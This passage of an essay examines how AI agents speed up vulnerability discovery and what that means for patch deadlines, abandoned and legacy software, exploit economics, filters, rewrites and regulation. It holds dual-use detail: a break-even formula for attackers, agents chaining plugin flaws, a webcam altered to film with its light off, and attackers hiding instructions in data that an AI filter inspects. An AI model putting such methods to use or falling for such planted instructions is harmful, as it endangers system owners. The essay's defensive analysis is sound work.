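Disclosure rules allow for the time that installation takes. Anthropic's policy allows the usual 90 days for a fix and up to another 45 before the company publishes the details. That extra time is close to Verizon's median patching time, so about half of the repairs that organisations eventually make would be in place by then. However, the delay withholds only the explanation of the flaw, which an agent may need a day to work out from the patch once it is public.

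Keeping a flaw secret for longer before the patch also has risks. PHP's flaws drew serious attention in August after a review by AI companies, and Amazon recorded an attempted exploit on 17 October, four days before the patches. EconoTimes' *PHP Patched Two Critical Flaws Amid AI Research and Exploit Attempts* (2026) adds that Amazon couldn't tell whether the attempt would have worked on real systems. If several people search the same code with similar models, longer secrecy gives others more time to find the flaw.

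Governments have started to shorten the time allowed for installing patches. On 10 June 2026, CISA (2026) ordered federal agencies to patch the riskiest flaws faster and let them put off the least risky, partly because AI may shorten the time between a patch's release and attacks on the flaw it fixes. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* sets out the four yes-or-no questions that determine the deadline. The table covers every combination of answers. "Automatable" means that attackers can reliably automate an attack from finding the target to exploiting it, and "full control" includes access to all the information on the system.

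| System and flaw | On CISA's list of exploited flaws | Not on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Public system, automatable, full control | 3 days, plus a check for intruders | 3 days |
| Public system, full control | 3 days, plus a check for intruders | 14 days |
| Public system, automatable | 3 days | 14 days |
| Public system only | 14 days | 60 days |
| Internal system, automatable, full control | 3 days, plus a check for intruders | 60 days |
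| Internal system, automatable | 14 days | 60 days |
| Internal system, full control | 14 days | Next major upgrade |
| Internal system, neither | 14 days | Next major upgrade |

Agencies must meet these deadlines from 7 December 2026. FedRAMP (2026), which approves cloud services for the US government, requires providers to adopt matching rules by the same date. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) notes that the order doesn't apply to contractors, though agencies must review their contracts. In the PHP case, agencies had until 29 October to install the patches, eight days after they came out, according to Federal News Network's *CISA gives agencies days to patch critical PHP bugs* (2026).

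Concentrating on the riskiest flaws makes sense when organisations can patch only a fraction of the total, but the scheme depends on ratings that VulnCheck found for only 45.8 percent of CVE entries. Agencies must judge the rest themselves. AI agents could also make ratings out of date. If an agent can automate an attack that used to need a person, the deadline for patching a flaw that gives full control of a public system drops from 14 days to 3. On an internal machine, many flaws like those in Anthropic's kernel test could wait for the next major upgrade, because an attacker needs an existing account to use them. They may also not be on CISA's list, and their deadline would shorten only after someone had noticed an attack.

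Carlini and colleagues recommend automatic updates wherever possible and want software makers to release security fixes without waiting for the next scheduled version. They also suggest fixes that need no restart, which would remove one of the slowest steps. These measures don't remove the risk that a patch will break something. PHP's security team had known of signs of one of the flaws since 2024. It hesitated over possible fixes for months because they might break existing programs, create new ways to crash a server or require changes to many third-party add-ons. Waiting seemed safer than it was because nobody then knew how to use the flaw to take over a server.

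An administrator faces the same choice on a smaller scale. Suppose a week of testing lowers the chance that an update causes a $100,000 outage from 2 percent to 0.5 percent. The testing saves $1,500 on average. If a break-in would cost $1 million, the week's delay is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a break-in by less than 0.15 percentage points. That may be true of an internal payroll system, but it's unlikely for a public web server while attackers are scanning the internet for the flaw. Organisations with several machines that do the same job can reduce both risks by updating a few first and the rest a day later. A hospital whose only records server runs software that nobody fully understands has to test the patch on its most critical system.

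## Why old and unmaintained software is exposed

The hospital with one records server at least has a patch to test. Owners of other old systems never get a patch, or get one they can't install. The formula for exposure then has no installation day, so the machine stays exposed from the first working exploit until someone switches it off.

### What prevents a repair

When developers abandon an open-source package, nobody is left to read vulnerability reports or release fixes. Many plugins, the small packages that site owners use to extend the website software WordPress, are at risk of this. Help Net Security's *$20 per zero-day is already the WordPress plugin reality* puts the total number of plugins, maintained and abandoned, at more than a million, many of them run by solo volunteers. Sucuri's *The Illusion of a Lock* (2026) reviews dozens of smaller plugins, some of which run on thousands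 of sites and sometimes go years without a significant update. The most common problem was an ordinary security check that looked correct in the code but failed when the reviewer tested it.

The maker of a product past its support period no longer issues patches for it, and patches for newer versions can increase the risk to its users. If a version of PHP older than those patched in October contains the same flaws, attackers can learn about them from the patches, while people running that version have nothing to install. Old releases can also endanger people who have updated. An AI agent described by Help Net Security found a way to return a WordPress plugin to an earlier release, recognised that this release had exploitable flaws, and combined the two into a working attack.

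Many devices have no practical way to receive updates. Schneier, in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, writes, without giving figures, that much of the software in internet-connected devices has no security team and some of it can't be patched. Even when an update exists, the owner may not install it. Schlarp, in *Everything I own, owned*, found that his microphone was running old firmware, the built-in software that controls a device. The maker supplied updates through a Windows program, and he uses Linux. Schlarp is a security engineer at Amazon, according to TechRadar's *Amazon security engineer hacks PC accessories with Claude Opus*, so most owners are unlikely to do better. *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* points out that someone may have to drive to a bank or hospital and press a button to update its printers and similar equipment.

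Operators of industrial and medical systems may have no opportunity to install a patch, even when one exists and they have the skill to install it. A chemical plant can't stop a controller in the middle of a process, and changing a medical device may require new safety tests or approval. Schneier says this kind of industrial software tends to be old.

The last obstacle is lost knowledge. A company may depend on a payroll program that an employee wrote 15 years ago, with no documentation or tests. Its current staff could change the code, but they couldn't tell whether the program would still calculate pay correctly.

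### Old components inside newer products

A new product can contain old software because developers build programs from packages that other people wrote. In *LLMs as Firmware Experts* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), AI agents searched the firmware of real devices for such packages and the published vulnerabilities that affect them. The agents reported an average of 28.5 per device. Human reviewers confirmed 82 percent of a sample of findings from this and four other tasks, so the true average is probably somewhat lower.

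One flawed component can affect many products. Unit 42's *The Frontier AI Vulnerability Burst* describes an AI search of open-source software by a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks. The team found 1,280 flaws in components, and 4,141 cases in which another program's code could reach one of these flaws. In 2,776 of those cases, it confirmed the danger with a working test attack. After a component is fixed, the developers of each program that uses it must still adopt the new version.

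Software teams often put off updating the outside components in their code. OpenSSF's *The AI Security Gap Hiding in Software Maintenance* (2026) reports a survey of 308 people who work on security in companies and open-source projects. It found that 83 percent worried about the work that frequent component updates create, and 44 percent felt prepared for it. The most common reason for delaying a fix was the risk of breaking something (28 percent), followed by lack of time (22 percent). Sixty percent said AI coding tools had increased the number of outside components in their code, which adds to the work. The article's author runs a company that helped sponsor the survey, and the answers measure how prepared people feel, which may differ from how many of their components are out of date.

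### How many machines make an attack worthwhile

Most criminals attack for money, so an unrepaired flaw matters to them only if using it pays. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, calculate the value of an attack as the profit from each victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the vulnerability and writing the exploit. Separating out the cost of attacking each machine gives

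profit = N × (p × v − c) − F

N is the number of vulnerable machines the attacker can reach, p is the share of attacks that end in a payment, v is the size of the payment, c is the cost of attacking one machine, and F is the fixed cost of the exploit. The attacker breaks even when

N = F / (p × v − c)

Suppose each attack on a machine costs $100 and one in 50 brings in $10,000. The average attack then brings in $200, for a profit of $100 per machine before the cost of writing the exploit. If an expert needs months to write the exploit and it costs $200,000, the attacker needs 2,000 machines to break even. If an AI agent writes it for $2,000, the attacker needs only 20. Attacking a program that runs on 500 machines would go from losing $150,000 to earning $48,000.

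The table shows how many machines an attacker needs at other invented costs and returns.

| Fixed cost of the exploit | $1,000 net return per machine | $100 | $10 | Zero or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | 200 | 2,000 | 20,000 | Never pays |
| $20,000 | 20 | 200 | 2,000 | Never pays |
| $2,000 | 2 | 20 | 200 | Never pays |

The formula explains why criminals have mostly ignored rarely used software. An exploit for a program with 10,000 users costs less than one for a program with 10 million, but not a thousand times less, as Carlini and colleagues point out in a 2025 paper. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the two exploits cost $50,000 and $1 million. The attacker then spends $5 per user on the small program and 10 cents per user on the large one. When both costs fall to a few hundred dollars, this difference hardly matters.

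There is some evidence that AI is lowering the cost of developing exploits. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Build WordPress Exploit Using OpenAI's GPT* reports that an AI model needed about ten hours and $25 of computing to find and combine flaws in the core of WordPress. Brokers reportedly pay up to $500,000 for an exploit that runs commands on a WordPress server. These amounts are not directly comparable, because the $25 excludes the researchers' time and a broker's price reflects demand as well as cost. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) notes that buyers pay for exclusive use of an exploit that works reliably. For the same reason, the $5 million to $7 million that the broker Crowdfense offered for iPhone zero-days in 2024 is a poor guide to the cost of attacking an old router.

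AI may also help attackers make more money from each victim. A typical ransomware group encrypts everyone's files and demands payment, because reading each victim's files to find the most damaging secret would take too long. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues tested how well language models could do that reading, using half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, the energy company. The models found personal secrets that a blackmailer could use, including an executive's affair. In a related test that looked for passwords and similar data, processing all the emails cost $60 to $100 with the cheapest suitable models, or 40 to 67 cents per employee. The researchers didn't test whether victims would pay more as a result. But if the average income in the example rose from $200 to $300 per machine, the number of machines needed would fall from 20 to about 10.

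### Searching many programs briefly

An attacker who can make money from almost any program can look for the ones that are easiest to break. In *Fuzzing at Scale*, Nikolić and Jain (2024) searched this way with conventional fuzzers. They collected 5,467 programs from the Ubuntu version of Linux and ran two fuzzers on them, each for three days on 30 processor cores, for a total of about 47 minutes of processor time per program. They found 4,908 bugs in 675 of the programs, roughly one per 53 minutes of processor time, and the fuzzers were still finding more when the time ran out.

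Nikolić and Jain argue that a broad search finds bugs faster than a deep one because fuzzing any single program brings diminishing returns. They didn't compare the two kinds of search directly. However, they left out a set of programs that Google had already fuzzed heavily, because they thought a few more days of fuzzing were very unlikely to find anything new in them.

The repeated-run model supports this argument. In the imaginary program with 40 vulnerabilities, 1,000 runs find about 27 of them, while ten runs find between seven and eight. An attacker who divides 1,000 runs among 100 such programs would therefore find about 760 vulnerabilities. Spreading runs this way helps only an attacker who doesn't mind which programs turn out to be weak. A spy who wants to get into one ministry has to search the software that the ministry uses.

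The count of 4,908 bugs overstates the danger. Nikolić and Jain treated every distinct crash record as a separate bug, so one mistake in the code could count several times. About two-thirds of the crashes came from invalid memory access, which attackers can sometimes exploit, but the researchers didn't determine how many were exploitable. Some of the programs may also never receive data from an outsider. When the researchers asked the maintainers of Ubuntu and Debian for an automatic way to sort and report the bugs, they learned that none existed and that they should contact each program's developers, but the developers of an abandoned program no longer respond.

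AI agents have since run similar searches for other kinds of flaws. Researchers from TrendAI and CHT Security scanned WordPress plugins for 72 hours and found more than 300 critical zero-days, for about $20 each on average. They then checked every flaw by hand, which took 30 to 60 minutes each, or 150 to 300 hours for 300 flaws. Steven Yu of TrendAI told Help Net Security that the price depends heavily on code quality, which varies widely among WordPress plugins, and that other software might not give the same results.

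In two months, Unit 42 searched 3,915 projects and found 14,090 vulnerabilities. Only 4 percent were memory or calculation errors, which fuzzers are good at finding. Most were mistakes such as letting a user see or change something that belongs to someone else. Years of fuzzing may therefore have removed few of these mistakes, whatever the program's age.

The 3,833 projects in Go, JavaScript and TypeScript, many of them small packages, averaged 1.6 flaws each, while 70 projects in PHP, Java and C or C++, which included many large applications, averaged 92. Unit 42 doesn't say how much computing each group used, so the figures can't show whether small packages or large applications yielded more flaws for the same amount of computing.

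Only 85 of the 14,090 flaws matched anything in public records. If others had already found most of them, the overlap should have been larger, even though reports often stay private for months. An attacker who searches a neglected project therefore has a good chance of finding a flaw its maintainers don't know about. Unit 42's parent company sells a product that blocks attacks on unpatched software, so it benefits if customers think the problem is large.

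None of these searches was designed to measure how age or neglect affects the number of flaws. Neglected code could be safer than it seems if it is small and does little. But code that experts have already inspected can still have flaws. Forescout, a security company, used AI to find four zero-days in OpenNDS, a program that shows login pages on public Wi-Fi networks. Forescout's researchers had already examined the program by hand and missed one of the four.

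### Programs without public source code

Much old software is available only as machine code, the instructions that a processor runs. Machine code lacks the programmer's comments and most of the structure that makes source code readable. Specialists can reconstruct some of this, but the work is slow, which gave closed programs some protection. *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* argues that this now looks like the weakest defence, because agents can translate machine code back into source code or reason about it directly.

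At Anthropic, Carlini and colleagues tested this with Claude Mythos Preview. They had the model reconstruct a program's source code, then gave an agent both the reconstruction and the original program. Because the reconstruction could contain mistakes, they told the agent to check its ideas against the original. They ran the agent many times, as they had with open-source programs. It found flaws in closed-source browsers and operating systems, including some that would let an outsider shut down servers and firmware flaws that gave full control of smartphones. They don't say how many programs they tried or how often the agent failed, and in April they couldn't publish details because none of the flaws had a public patch.

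*Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries* (Lee, Kim and Zhang, 2026) reports tests on 20 Windows components that run with high privileges and contain 64 vulnerable functions that other programs can call. Working from the machine code, OpenAI's Codex found 61 of the 64 and Claude Code found 49. The researchers' own system, SLYP, found all of them, while the best conventional analyser found at most 35 and raised many false alarms.

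Proving the flaws were real was much harder. SLYP confirmed the flaw with a crash in 67.5 percent of cases. Codex and Claude Code confirmed none with their standard tools, but did about as well as SLYP once the researchers gave them its tools for examining and debugging Windows programs. The lack of source code had therefore become mainly a problem of tools, and someone who builds them once can use them on many programs. SLYP has also found 39 zero-days in Windows, which earned the researchers $203,000 in rewards.

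Windows is easier to search for vulnerabilities than much old firmware. In Lee and colleagues' example, the functions still have names that reveal what they do, such as "SetPrintTicket", while many firmware files have no such names. Anyone can also run Windows on an ordinary computer and see when it crashes. To test an old factory controller this way, an attacker needs the controller or a good simulation of it.

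### Heelan's prediction about household devices

In the January 2026 article *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, Heelan was almost certain that someone could give an agent the firmware of a huge number of devices, such as routers and internet-connected cameras, and get working exploits in less than a week of work. The agent would use Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2, both publicly available at the time.

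Two earlier results made this plausible. In December 2025, *TP-Link Tapo C200* (evilsocket, 2025) described flaws found in a home camera. A person led the work and used AI to explore the firmware and help interpret its machine code. The month before, Zhang and colleagues had gone further, using agents that searched the firmware of about 49 devices without a person directing each step. The agents reported 1,802 vulnerabilities. The researchers checked 200 and confirmed 142, which suggests that about 1,280 of the total were real.

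Each device took an average of 2.3 hours and 17.4 million tokens. At the $1 per million tokens that Heelan paid for Opus 4.5, that would cost about $17. A single agent working on the firmware used only 0.2 million tokens, but it reported one flaw per device instead of 37 because it stopped early and forgot what it had read. The scaffold in Zhang and colleagues' system made the extra tokens useful by dividing the work among many agents and keeping a shared record.

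These results don't confirm Heelan's prediction, because the agents reported flaws but didn't write exploits. Zhang and colleagues also counted a flaw as real if an attacker could use it after joining the device's Wi-Fi network and logging in with a valid password. Many such flaws would be useless to a stranger on the internet.

Schlarp's later experiment came closer. He gave Claude Opus 5 the firmware of a webcam, a monitor, a microphone, a video adapter and a desk light, and asked it to work out how each device accepted updates and what hidden functions it had. The agent worked for about 13 hours on the five devices, and Schlarp sent it 98 messages, some of which only told it to continue. Four had no effective protection against altered firmware. With the agent's help, Schlarp changed the webcam's firmware so that its recording light stayed off while it filmed.

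The light was the only one of the five devices that connected by Wi-Fi, and the only one that checked whether an update came from its maker. After 2.4 hours of work and ten messages, the agent found a way for anyone on the same network to turn that check off. Schlarp says he also took control of a Dell display and an Eaton backup power supply, but he hasn't published the details. He is an expert who had the devices in front of him and chose them because they were on his desk, so the experiment doesn't show how often an amateur would succeed with a router.

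*No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* found that simply asking an agent to find vulnerabilities in firmware mostly produced guesses that were hard to check and often wrong. In one case, the agent reported a flaw in a device's Bluetooth encryption because the keys stored in the firmware file were blank, then revised its conclusion when the researchers required it to validate the finding. The agent did better when it could study a component's public source code and then check whether the device used the vulnerable part.

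Household devices still have flaws to find. Gibson (2026), in *TrendAI Zero Day Initiative awards over $1,2m at Pwn2Own*, reports that contestants in October demonstrated 98 zero-days in products including printers, smart-home devices and phones. They won $1,262,000, or about $12,900 per zero-day, but Gibson doesn't say how many of them used AI. Heelan's time estimate looks about right, and even cautious, for the few devices that Schlarp tried. Testing the rest of the prediction would require running agents on hundreds of routers and cameras and counting the exploits that work without a password.

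### What still protects old systems

Many vulnerable devices are hard to reach. Someone on another continent can't send data to a USB microphone, and a home router normally blocks outsiders from connecting to a desk light. But owners often connect more to the internet than they should, as with the thousands of ActiveMQ servers left open to attack in April.

Isolation also fails once an attacker controls a neighbouring machine. Schlarp imagines malicious software that spreads from an infected computer to the devices around it and uses an AI service to learn how each one works. He argues that the need to study each model of device separately, and to have the device itself to test an attack, has prevented this until now. AI agents can study the devices, and software on an infected computer can test attacks on the devices already attached to it. He has no evidence that anyone has built such a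 program.

Unusual software is protected in a different way, because an agent needs a copy to practise on. Schneier makes this point about programs that AI writes for a single user, whose code an outside attacker usually can't get. The same is true of a booking system that a hospital wrote for itself in 2008. The protection ends if an intruder gets in by another route and copies the program, since an agent can then search it for vulnerabilities offline.

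Unusual settings protect software less than they used to. An exploit written for one version or configuration often fails on another, and adapting it by hand for 20 customers of an obscure product was rarely worth a week of an expert's time. An agent can adapt it for the price of another run, if the attacker can find out the settings. In the WordPress search, the agents got stuck when an exploit needed a working payment account, a valid login or a code sent to a phone. A criminal could supply some of these, but that would take human work for every target.

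Some devices are not worth attacking for money. If breaking into a desk light earns nothing, it won't be profitable however cheap the exploit becomes, as the last column of the table shows. This protects owners only from attackers who want a ransom. A spy may want an old router because traffic sent through it looks as if it comes from an ordinary home, and someone who wants to cause disruption may not need to make money.

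The work of collecting ransoms also limits how many attacks a group can carry out. According to Carlini and colleagues' 2025 paper, ransomware groups have ready-made tools for this, so the cost is relatively low. But someone still has to negotiate with victims and move the payments without getting caught. If a group can handle only 50 victims a month, cheaper exploits give it more potential victims to choose from but don't let it extort more of them. It would probably choose the richest, so a small clinic might remain safe. AI could also take over some of the negotiating, which would weaken this limit.

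By VulnCheck's count, the number of new flaws that attackers exploit within a month has barely changed since 2024, although far more flaws are published. This fits the idea that something other than the supply of flaws limits criminals' attacks. But few people monitor old cameras or printers, so such counts are most likely to miss attacks on the most neglected systems.

These protections are weakest for old equipment that its owners can't do without. Suppose that only 30 hospitals use a model of scanner. At the $200,000 fixed cost in the earlier example, an attacker would need a net return of nearly $6,700 per hospital to break even. If the fixed cost were $2,000, the attacker would need only about $67 per hospital. A hospital that has to cancel operations may pay far more than that, so the small number of scanners would no longer protect it. The hospital's safety would then depend mainly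 on whether the attacker could reach the scanner.

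## Protecting software that will not be patched

A hospital can make an old scanner harder to reach without changing it. It can move the scanner to a separate part of its network and set a firewall so that the scanner exchanges data only with the archive that stores its images. If 2,000 computers could reach the scanner before, only the archive can now, so an attacker who takes over a receptionist's computer has to break into the archive first.

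This kind of isolation works for any program, even one whose flaws are unknown. For a device that can't accept updates, it may be the only protection short of removal. It does little for software that strangers must be able to reach, such as a public website, or for the routers and firewalls at the edge of a network.

Most of the cost is labour, because someone has to find each old device, learn which connections it needs and keep the rules up to date. At three hours per device, a hospital with 400 of them would need 1,200 hours, or more than seven months of one person's time. Every exception, such as a connection for the maker's remote repairs, gives attackers another way in. A device with no connections is safer, but staff then have to move its data by hand, often on USB sticks that can carry malicious software.

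### Blocking attacks before they arrive

Owners who can't isolate a program can put a filter in front of it. A virtual patch is a filter rule that blocks inputs known to trigger a particular flaw but leaves the flaw in place. For the FFmpeg bug, a rule could reject any video with tens of thousands of slices in one frame. OffSeq's *Tech Coalition ‘Athena’ Targets OSS Vulnerabilities Ahead of Disclosure* describes an industry group that uses virtual patches to protect popular open-source packages before a fix is public.

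Someone has to know about a flaw before they can write a rule for it, and some flaws are hard to describe in a rule. To block the Graylog attack, for example, a filter would have to identify who sent each request and who owned each account. Attackers can also vary an input until it gets past the rule, and an agent with its own copy of the filter can try thousands of variations. Stricter rules block more legitimate use. On a website with a million requests a day, a filter that wrongly blocks one in 10,000 would block 100 legitimate requests daily.

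Schneier imagines AI systems that continuously inspect incoming data and block attacks on legacy software that nobody can reliably patch. He considers this less powerful than automatic patching but still valuable. Using a leading model could be expensive. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens for Mythos 5.2, so inspecting a million 1,000-token requests a day would cost $8,000 a day. Smaller models would cost much less but might miss more attacks. Attackers could also hide instructions to the model in the data it inspects, and Schneier says it is unclear whether anyone will ever solve that problem.

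### Repairs by someone other than the maker

Makers of commercial software decide when their customers get security patches. In Schneier's optimistic future, AI agents would find and fix flaws in the programs an organisation uses without waiting for the maker. He says licence agreements would have to change first, which would raise questions about compatibility, the right to repair and liability. For example, if a hospital patched its own scanner and it then produced a wrong image, a new licence would have to settle whether the maker was still responsible.

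Legal permission to patch wouldn't let owners fix every product. Owners usually lack the source code, and Schneier expects AI to have more trouble patching software when it works outside the maker's development process. Some devices accept only updates that their maker has approved, which blocks updates from owners as well as attackers. The tools can also be expensive. One reader of Schneier's essay pays $100,000 per licence for a compiler, the program that turns source code into machine code, and can't afford to let AI agents use it freely.

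Open-source licences already let anyone change the code, but abandoned projects still go unrepaired. Many device makers build cJSON, a small library for reading a common data format, into their firmware. In *33 Vulnerabilities in cJSON*, Coopersmith (2026) passed on a researcher's account of 33 flaws, found with AI and some manual testing. Development had almost stopped four years earlier. People had already reported several of the flaws and posted fixes for a few, but the maintainers never adopted the fixes. The researcher warned users not to simply apply them, because some introduce new bugs. A few of the 33 flaws are less dangerous because they cause crashes only in a special test version of the program.

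In June 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) announced Akrites, a joint project with companies including Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI. Akrites coordinates repairs with maintainers, and will act as "maintainer of last resort" for critical packages that have no maintainer. On a security mailing list, Emily Shepherd objected that a licence may allow outsiders to publish a changed copy of a program but not to use its name. Rainbolt (2026), in *Re: Some Changes to GNOME Security Tracking*, replied that Akrites could rename the copy, and gave cJSON as an example of a project that would otherwise stay vulnerable. Renaming would resolve the legal objection, but every product that contains the old library would still have to switch to the renamed copy.

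Akrites promises fixes for the latest version of a package, which doesn't help organisations stuck on an old one. Several banks are trying to solve this by sharing the cost of patching the old versions they still use. If a repair takes 200 hours and 20 banks need it, each pays for ten hours. The Linux Foundation's *FINOS Announces Intent to Form OSERA* (2026) reports a pilot in which the software company Moderne patched old versions of four Java packages, and three banks confirmed they could bring the patched versions into their systems. The group plans to maintain such patches for only 12 or 24 months, so members still have to upgrade eventually.

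*How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026) lists five industry projects of this kind that began between May and July. IBM and Red Hat committed $5 billion to one of them, Lightwell, according to Arghire. Another is Athena, the group that uses virtual patches. By its launch in June, it had processed more than 20,000 findings and produced 2,000 patches across 500 projects, according to Help Net Security's *The Chainguard Athena coalition already shipped 2,000 patches* (2026). Chainguard, the company behind Athena, also adopts retired open-source projects. It chooses them for their proven use and the risk that nobody will maintain them, according to IT Brew's *An ‘EmeritOSS’ effort maintains archived open-source projects* (2026).

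Repair groups that favour critical or widely used software will rarely choose a plugin with 300 users, and they can't repair a booking system that a hospital wrote for itself. AI has made these small targets more profitable to attack, but outsiders don't have much more reason to repair them than before.

Anthropic is offering $35 million in credits for its models to organisations that help secure open-source software. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) lists three uses for the credits: patching flaws in popular projects, automating scans and repairs in ways that other projects can copy, and redesigning software to resist whole classes of attack.

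Credits pay for computing but not for people. TNW's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) notes that they help only projects that already have someone to use them. At the $1,280 that OpenAI spent on each Linux flaw and its patch, $35 million in credits would pay for about 27,000 more. But maintainers are already far behind with Anthropic's findings, so the shortage of maintainers would limit repairs long before the credits ran out. Anthropic had earlier donated $4 million in cash to open-source organisations, and cash can pay for people's time. Even well-funded companies lack the people to make repairs. Poireault reports that banks told Chainguard AI had let them find vulnerabilities they weren't equipped to fix.

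### Rewriting the program

In 2000 the programmer Joel Spolsky called rewriting a program from scratch the worst strategic mistake a software company can make. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) argues that AI has changed this, because agents can use the old program as a specification and check their work against it. A rewrite can also move a program to a memory-safe language, which prevents most memory-safety errors. Rust, for example, catches many of these errors before the program runs, and stops the program if it tries to write past the end of a list.

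Bun, a tool that runs JavaScript outside the browser, had many such errors. Its developers had written it in Zig, a language that leaves much of the memory management to the programmer. In May 2026 Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, used Claude to translate all 535,496 lines into Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes running up to 64 agents at a time. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust version and two others looked for mistakes in it. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, agents spent about 12 hours fixing some 1,600 errors that stopped the code from compiling, and then worked through the failing tests. After 11 days, the new version passed every test.

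Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and used a Claude model that wasn't yet public. A second example comes from GitHub, which ported the software that runs its Copilot coding agent to Rust. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, writes that a rewrite of this size wasn't affordable before agents. GitHub replaced one component at a time and kept releasing new versions. The work took about 14.5 weeks and 128 sets of changes, with automated tests and human review, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026). The old code was in TypeScript, which is already memory-safe, so the port is better evidence about the cost of rewriting than about security.

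The table compares these ports with two other projects. Harbaugh and Davis describe an AI rewrite of the oldest part of LaunchDarkly's user interface. The Pragmatic Engineer's *We need to talk about migrations with AI* estimates how much it cost the software company Sentry to convert code between two closely related languages in 2021, without AI agents.

| Project | Size | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
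| Bun | 535,496 lines of old code | 11 days | about $165,000 for AI |
| GitHub Copilot | over 800,000 lines of new code | about 14.5 weeks | about $120,000 for AI, plus three weeks of an engineer's time |
| LaunchDarkly | 66,000 lines | limit of six weeks | limit of $10,000 for AI |
| Sentry, without AI | 95,000 lines | 1.5 years | $2–4 million for engineers |

Sumner thinks three engineers who knew Bun well would have needed a year. At the $300,000 per engineer used in the Sentry estimate, they would have cost $900,000, more than five times the AI bill. The time saved may matter more, because the team would have had to stop fixing bugs and security flaws for that year.

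### Old programs without tests

Bun was unusually easy to check. Its tests make more than a million comparisons between what the program does and what it should do. They are written in TypeScript, so they worked on both the Zig and Rust versions. Simon Willison's Weblog (2026) credits the tests with letting agents automate much of the port. Even so, the port introduced 19 known bugs, mostly where code looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. In one case, Rust left a step out of the finished program because the step was inside a check that runs only during development.

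The 15-year-old payroll program from the previous section has no tests. Its owners could record what the old program does and require the new one to give the same results, but this would test only the cases they recorded. If a pension rule affects one payslip in 10,000 and the team replays 5,000 payslips, there is a 61 percent chance that the rule affects none of them. Engineer's Codex acknowledges that agents miss an old system's hidden behaviour.

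*Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer* responds to a Microsoft job advertisement that set a goal of one engineer converting a million lines of code in a month. It calls the idea that a few engineers with AI could modernise a multi-million-line program in months dangerously naive, and warns that board members in government and finance would love to believe it. Sumner has since beaten the advertised pace, converting almost 1.5 million lines a month. This result answers the objection for a well-tested program whose creator is still in charge, but not for a bank's undocumented system.

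LaunchDarkly's project is closer to that harder case because its code had accumulated more than 12 years of shortcuts and postponed repairs. Harbaugh and Davis discuss how to prepare such code for agents and where the agents need human guidance. But LaunchDarkly still employed engineers who could give that guidance, and the owner of an abandoned program may not have any.

### What a memory-safe language leaves unsolved

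A memory-safe language can't protect the parts of a program outside its checks. About 4 percent of Bun's Rust code is in "unsafe" blocks, where the programmer has to get the memory handling right, and Bun still depends on large C and C++ libraries. Where the checks apply, they can make a flaw less dangerous. One counting mistake that the agents copied from the Zig code could have made Bun write past the end of a list. Rust stopped the program instead, so the mistake could cause a crash but not overwrite other data.

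A faithful translation also preserves logic flaws. Of the 33 flaws in cJSON, 13 are memory-safety errors and a way to make the program stop responding. The other 20 are logic errors, such as changing the wrong piece of data, and a careful port would copy them. The ActiveMQ flaw was in a program already written in a memory-safe language, Java.

Owners also have to install the new version, as with any other update. If a camera model can't receive updates, rewriting its firmware protects only the cameras that the maker hasn't sold yet.

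### Replacement and the law

Replacing a system ends the risk of a break-in through it, but owners often have a financial reason to wait. Suppose a hospital can buy a new scanner for $600,000 that lasts ten years, or $60,000 a year, and a break-in through the old one would cost the hospital $1 million. Ignoring repairs, the old scanner is cheaper to keep until the chance of a break-in passes 6 percent a year. This calculation leaves out harm to others, such as patients whose records a thief publishes, which is one reason for governments to set rules. In February 2026, for example, CISA ordered US federal agencies to remove edge devices that their makers no longer support.

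Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of software and connected devices to report vulnerabilities in their products that attackers are actively using. Under the law as adopted in 2024, most of the other duties begin on 11 December 2027. Makers will then have to fix vulnerabilities without delay and provide free security updates during a support period that reflects how long people are likely to use the product, normally at least five years. If they find a flaw in an open-source component, they must tell its maintainer and share any fix they have written. So the maker of a new device that contains cJSON couldn't leave a serious flaw unfixed just because the library's maintainers had stopped responding.

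The Act does much less for systems already in use. Products sold before December 2027 have to meet the new requirements only if someone substantially modifies them later, although the reporting duty covers them too. Medical devices fall under separate rules, so the Act doesn't require anyone to support the hospital's scanner. A factory controller may also outlast its support period by many years.

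Open-source foundations have lighter duties. They must keep a cybersecurity policy, report actively exploited vulnerabilities and cooperate with the authorities, but TNW notes that they are exempt from penalties. The Apache Software Foundation's *Open Source Community Unites to Build CRA-Compliant Cybersecurity Processes* announced a plan by seven foundations to write common specifications for secure development. Rules like these can't repair an abandoned project that no foundation or company supports.

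The US government has concentrated on coordination. According to Red Hat, an executive order called for a clearinghouse to coordinate finding and fixing vulnerabilities across critical infrastructure. In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme meant to provide one for open-source software and infrastructure companies. CISA's patching rules set no separate deadline for flaws that AI found. A clearinghouse can reduce duplicate reports and find someone to write a patch, but it can't install that patch on equipment that doesn't accept updates.

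### Restricting models to give defenders time

Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to its Glasswing partners to give defenders a head start. In August it began giving more customers the results of Mythos 5's work without direct access to the model. A customer might receive a suggested patch but couldn't ask the model for an exploit. In October Anthropic opened its most capable models to security professionals who qualify for one of three levels of access.

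Some evidence supports this approach. OpenAI's standard filters stopped GPT-5.5 in the ExploitGym test, so restrictions can prevent at least some misuse. People without access to a restricted model also benefit when the chosen organisations use it to repair shared software. For example, anyone who updates Firefox gets the fixes that Mozilla made with Mythos Preview.

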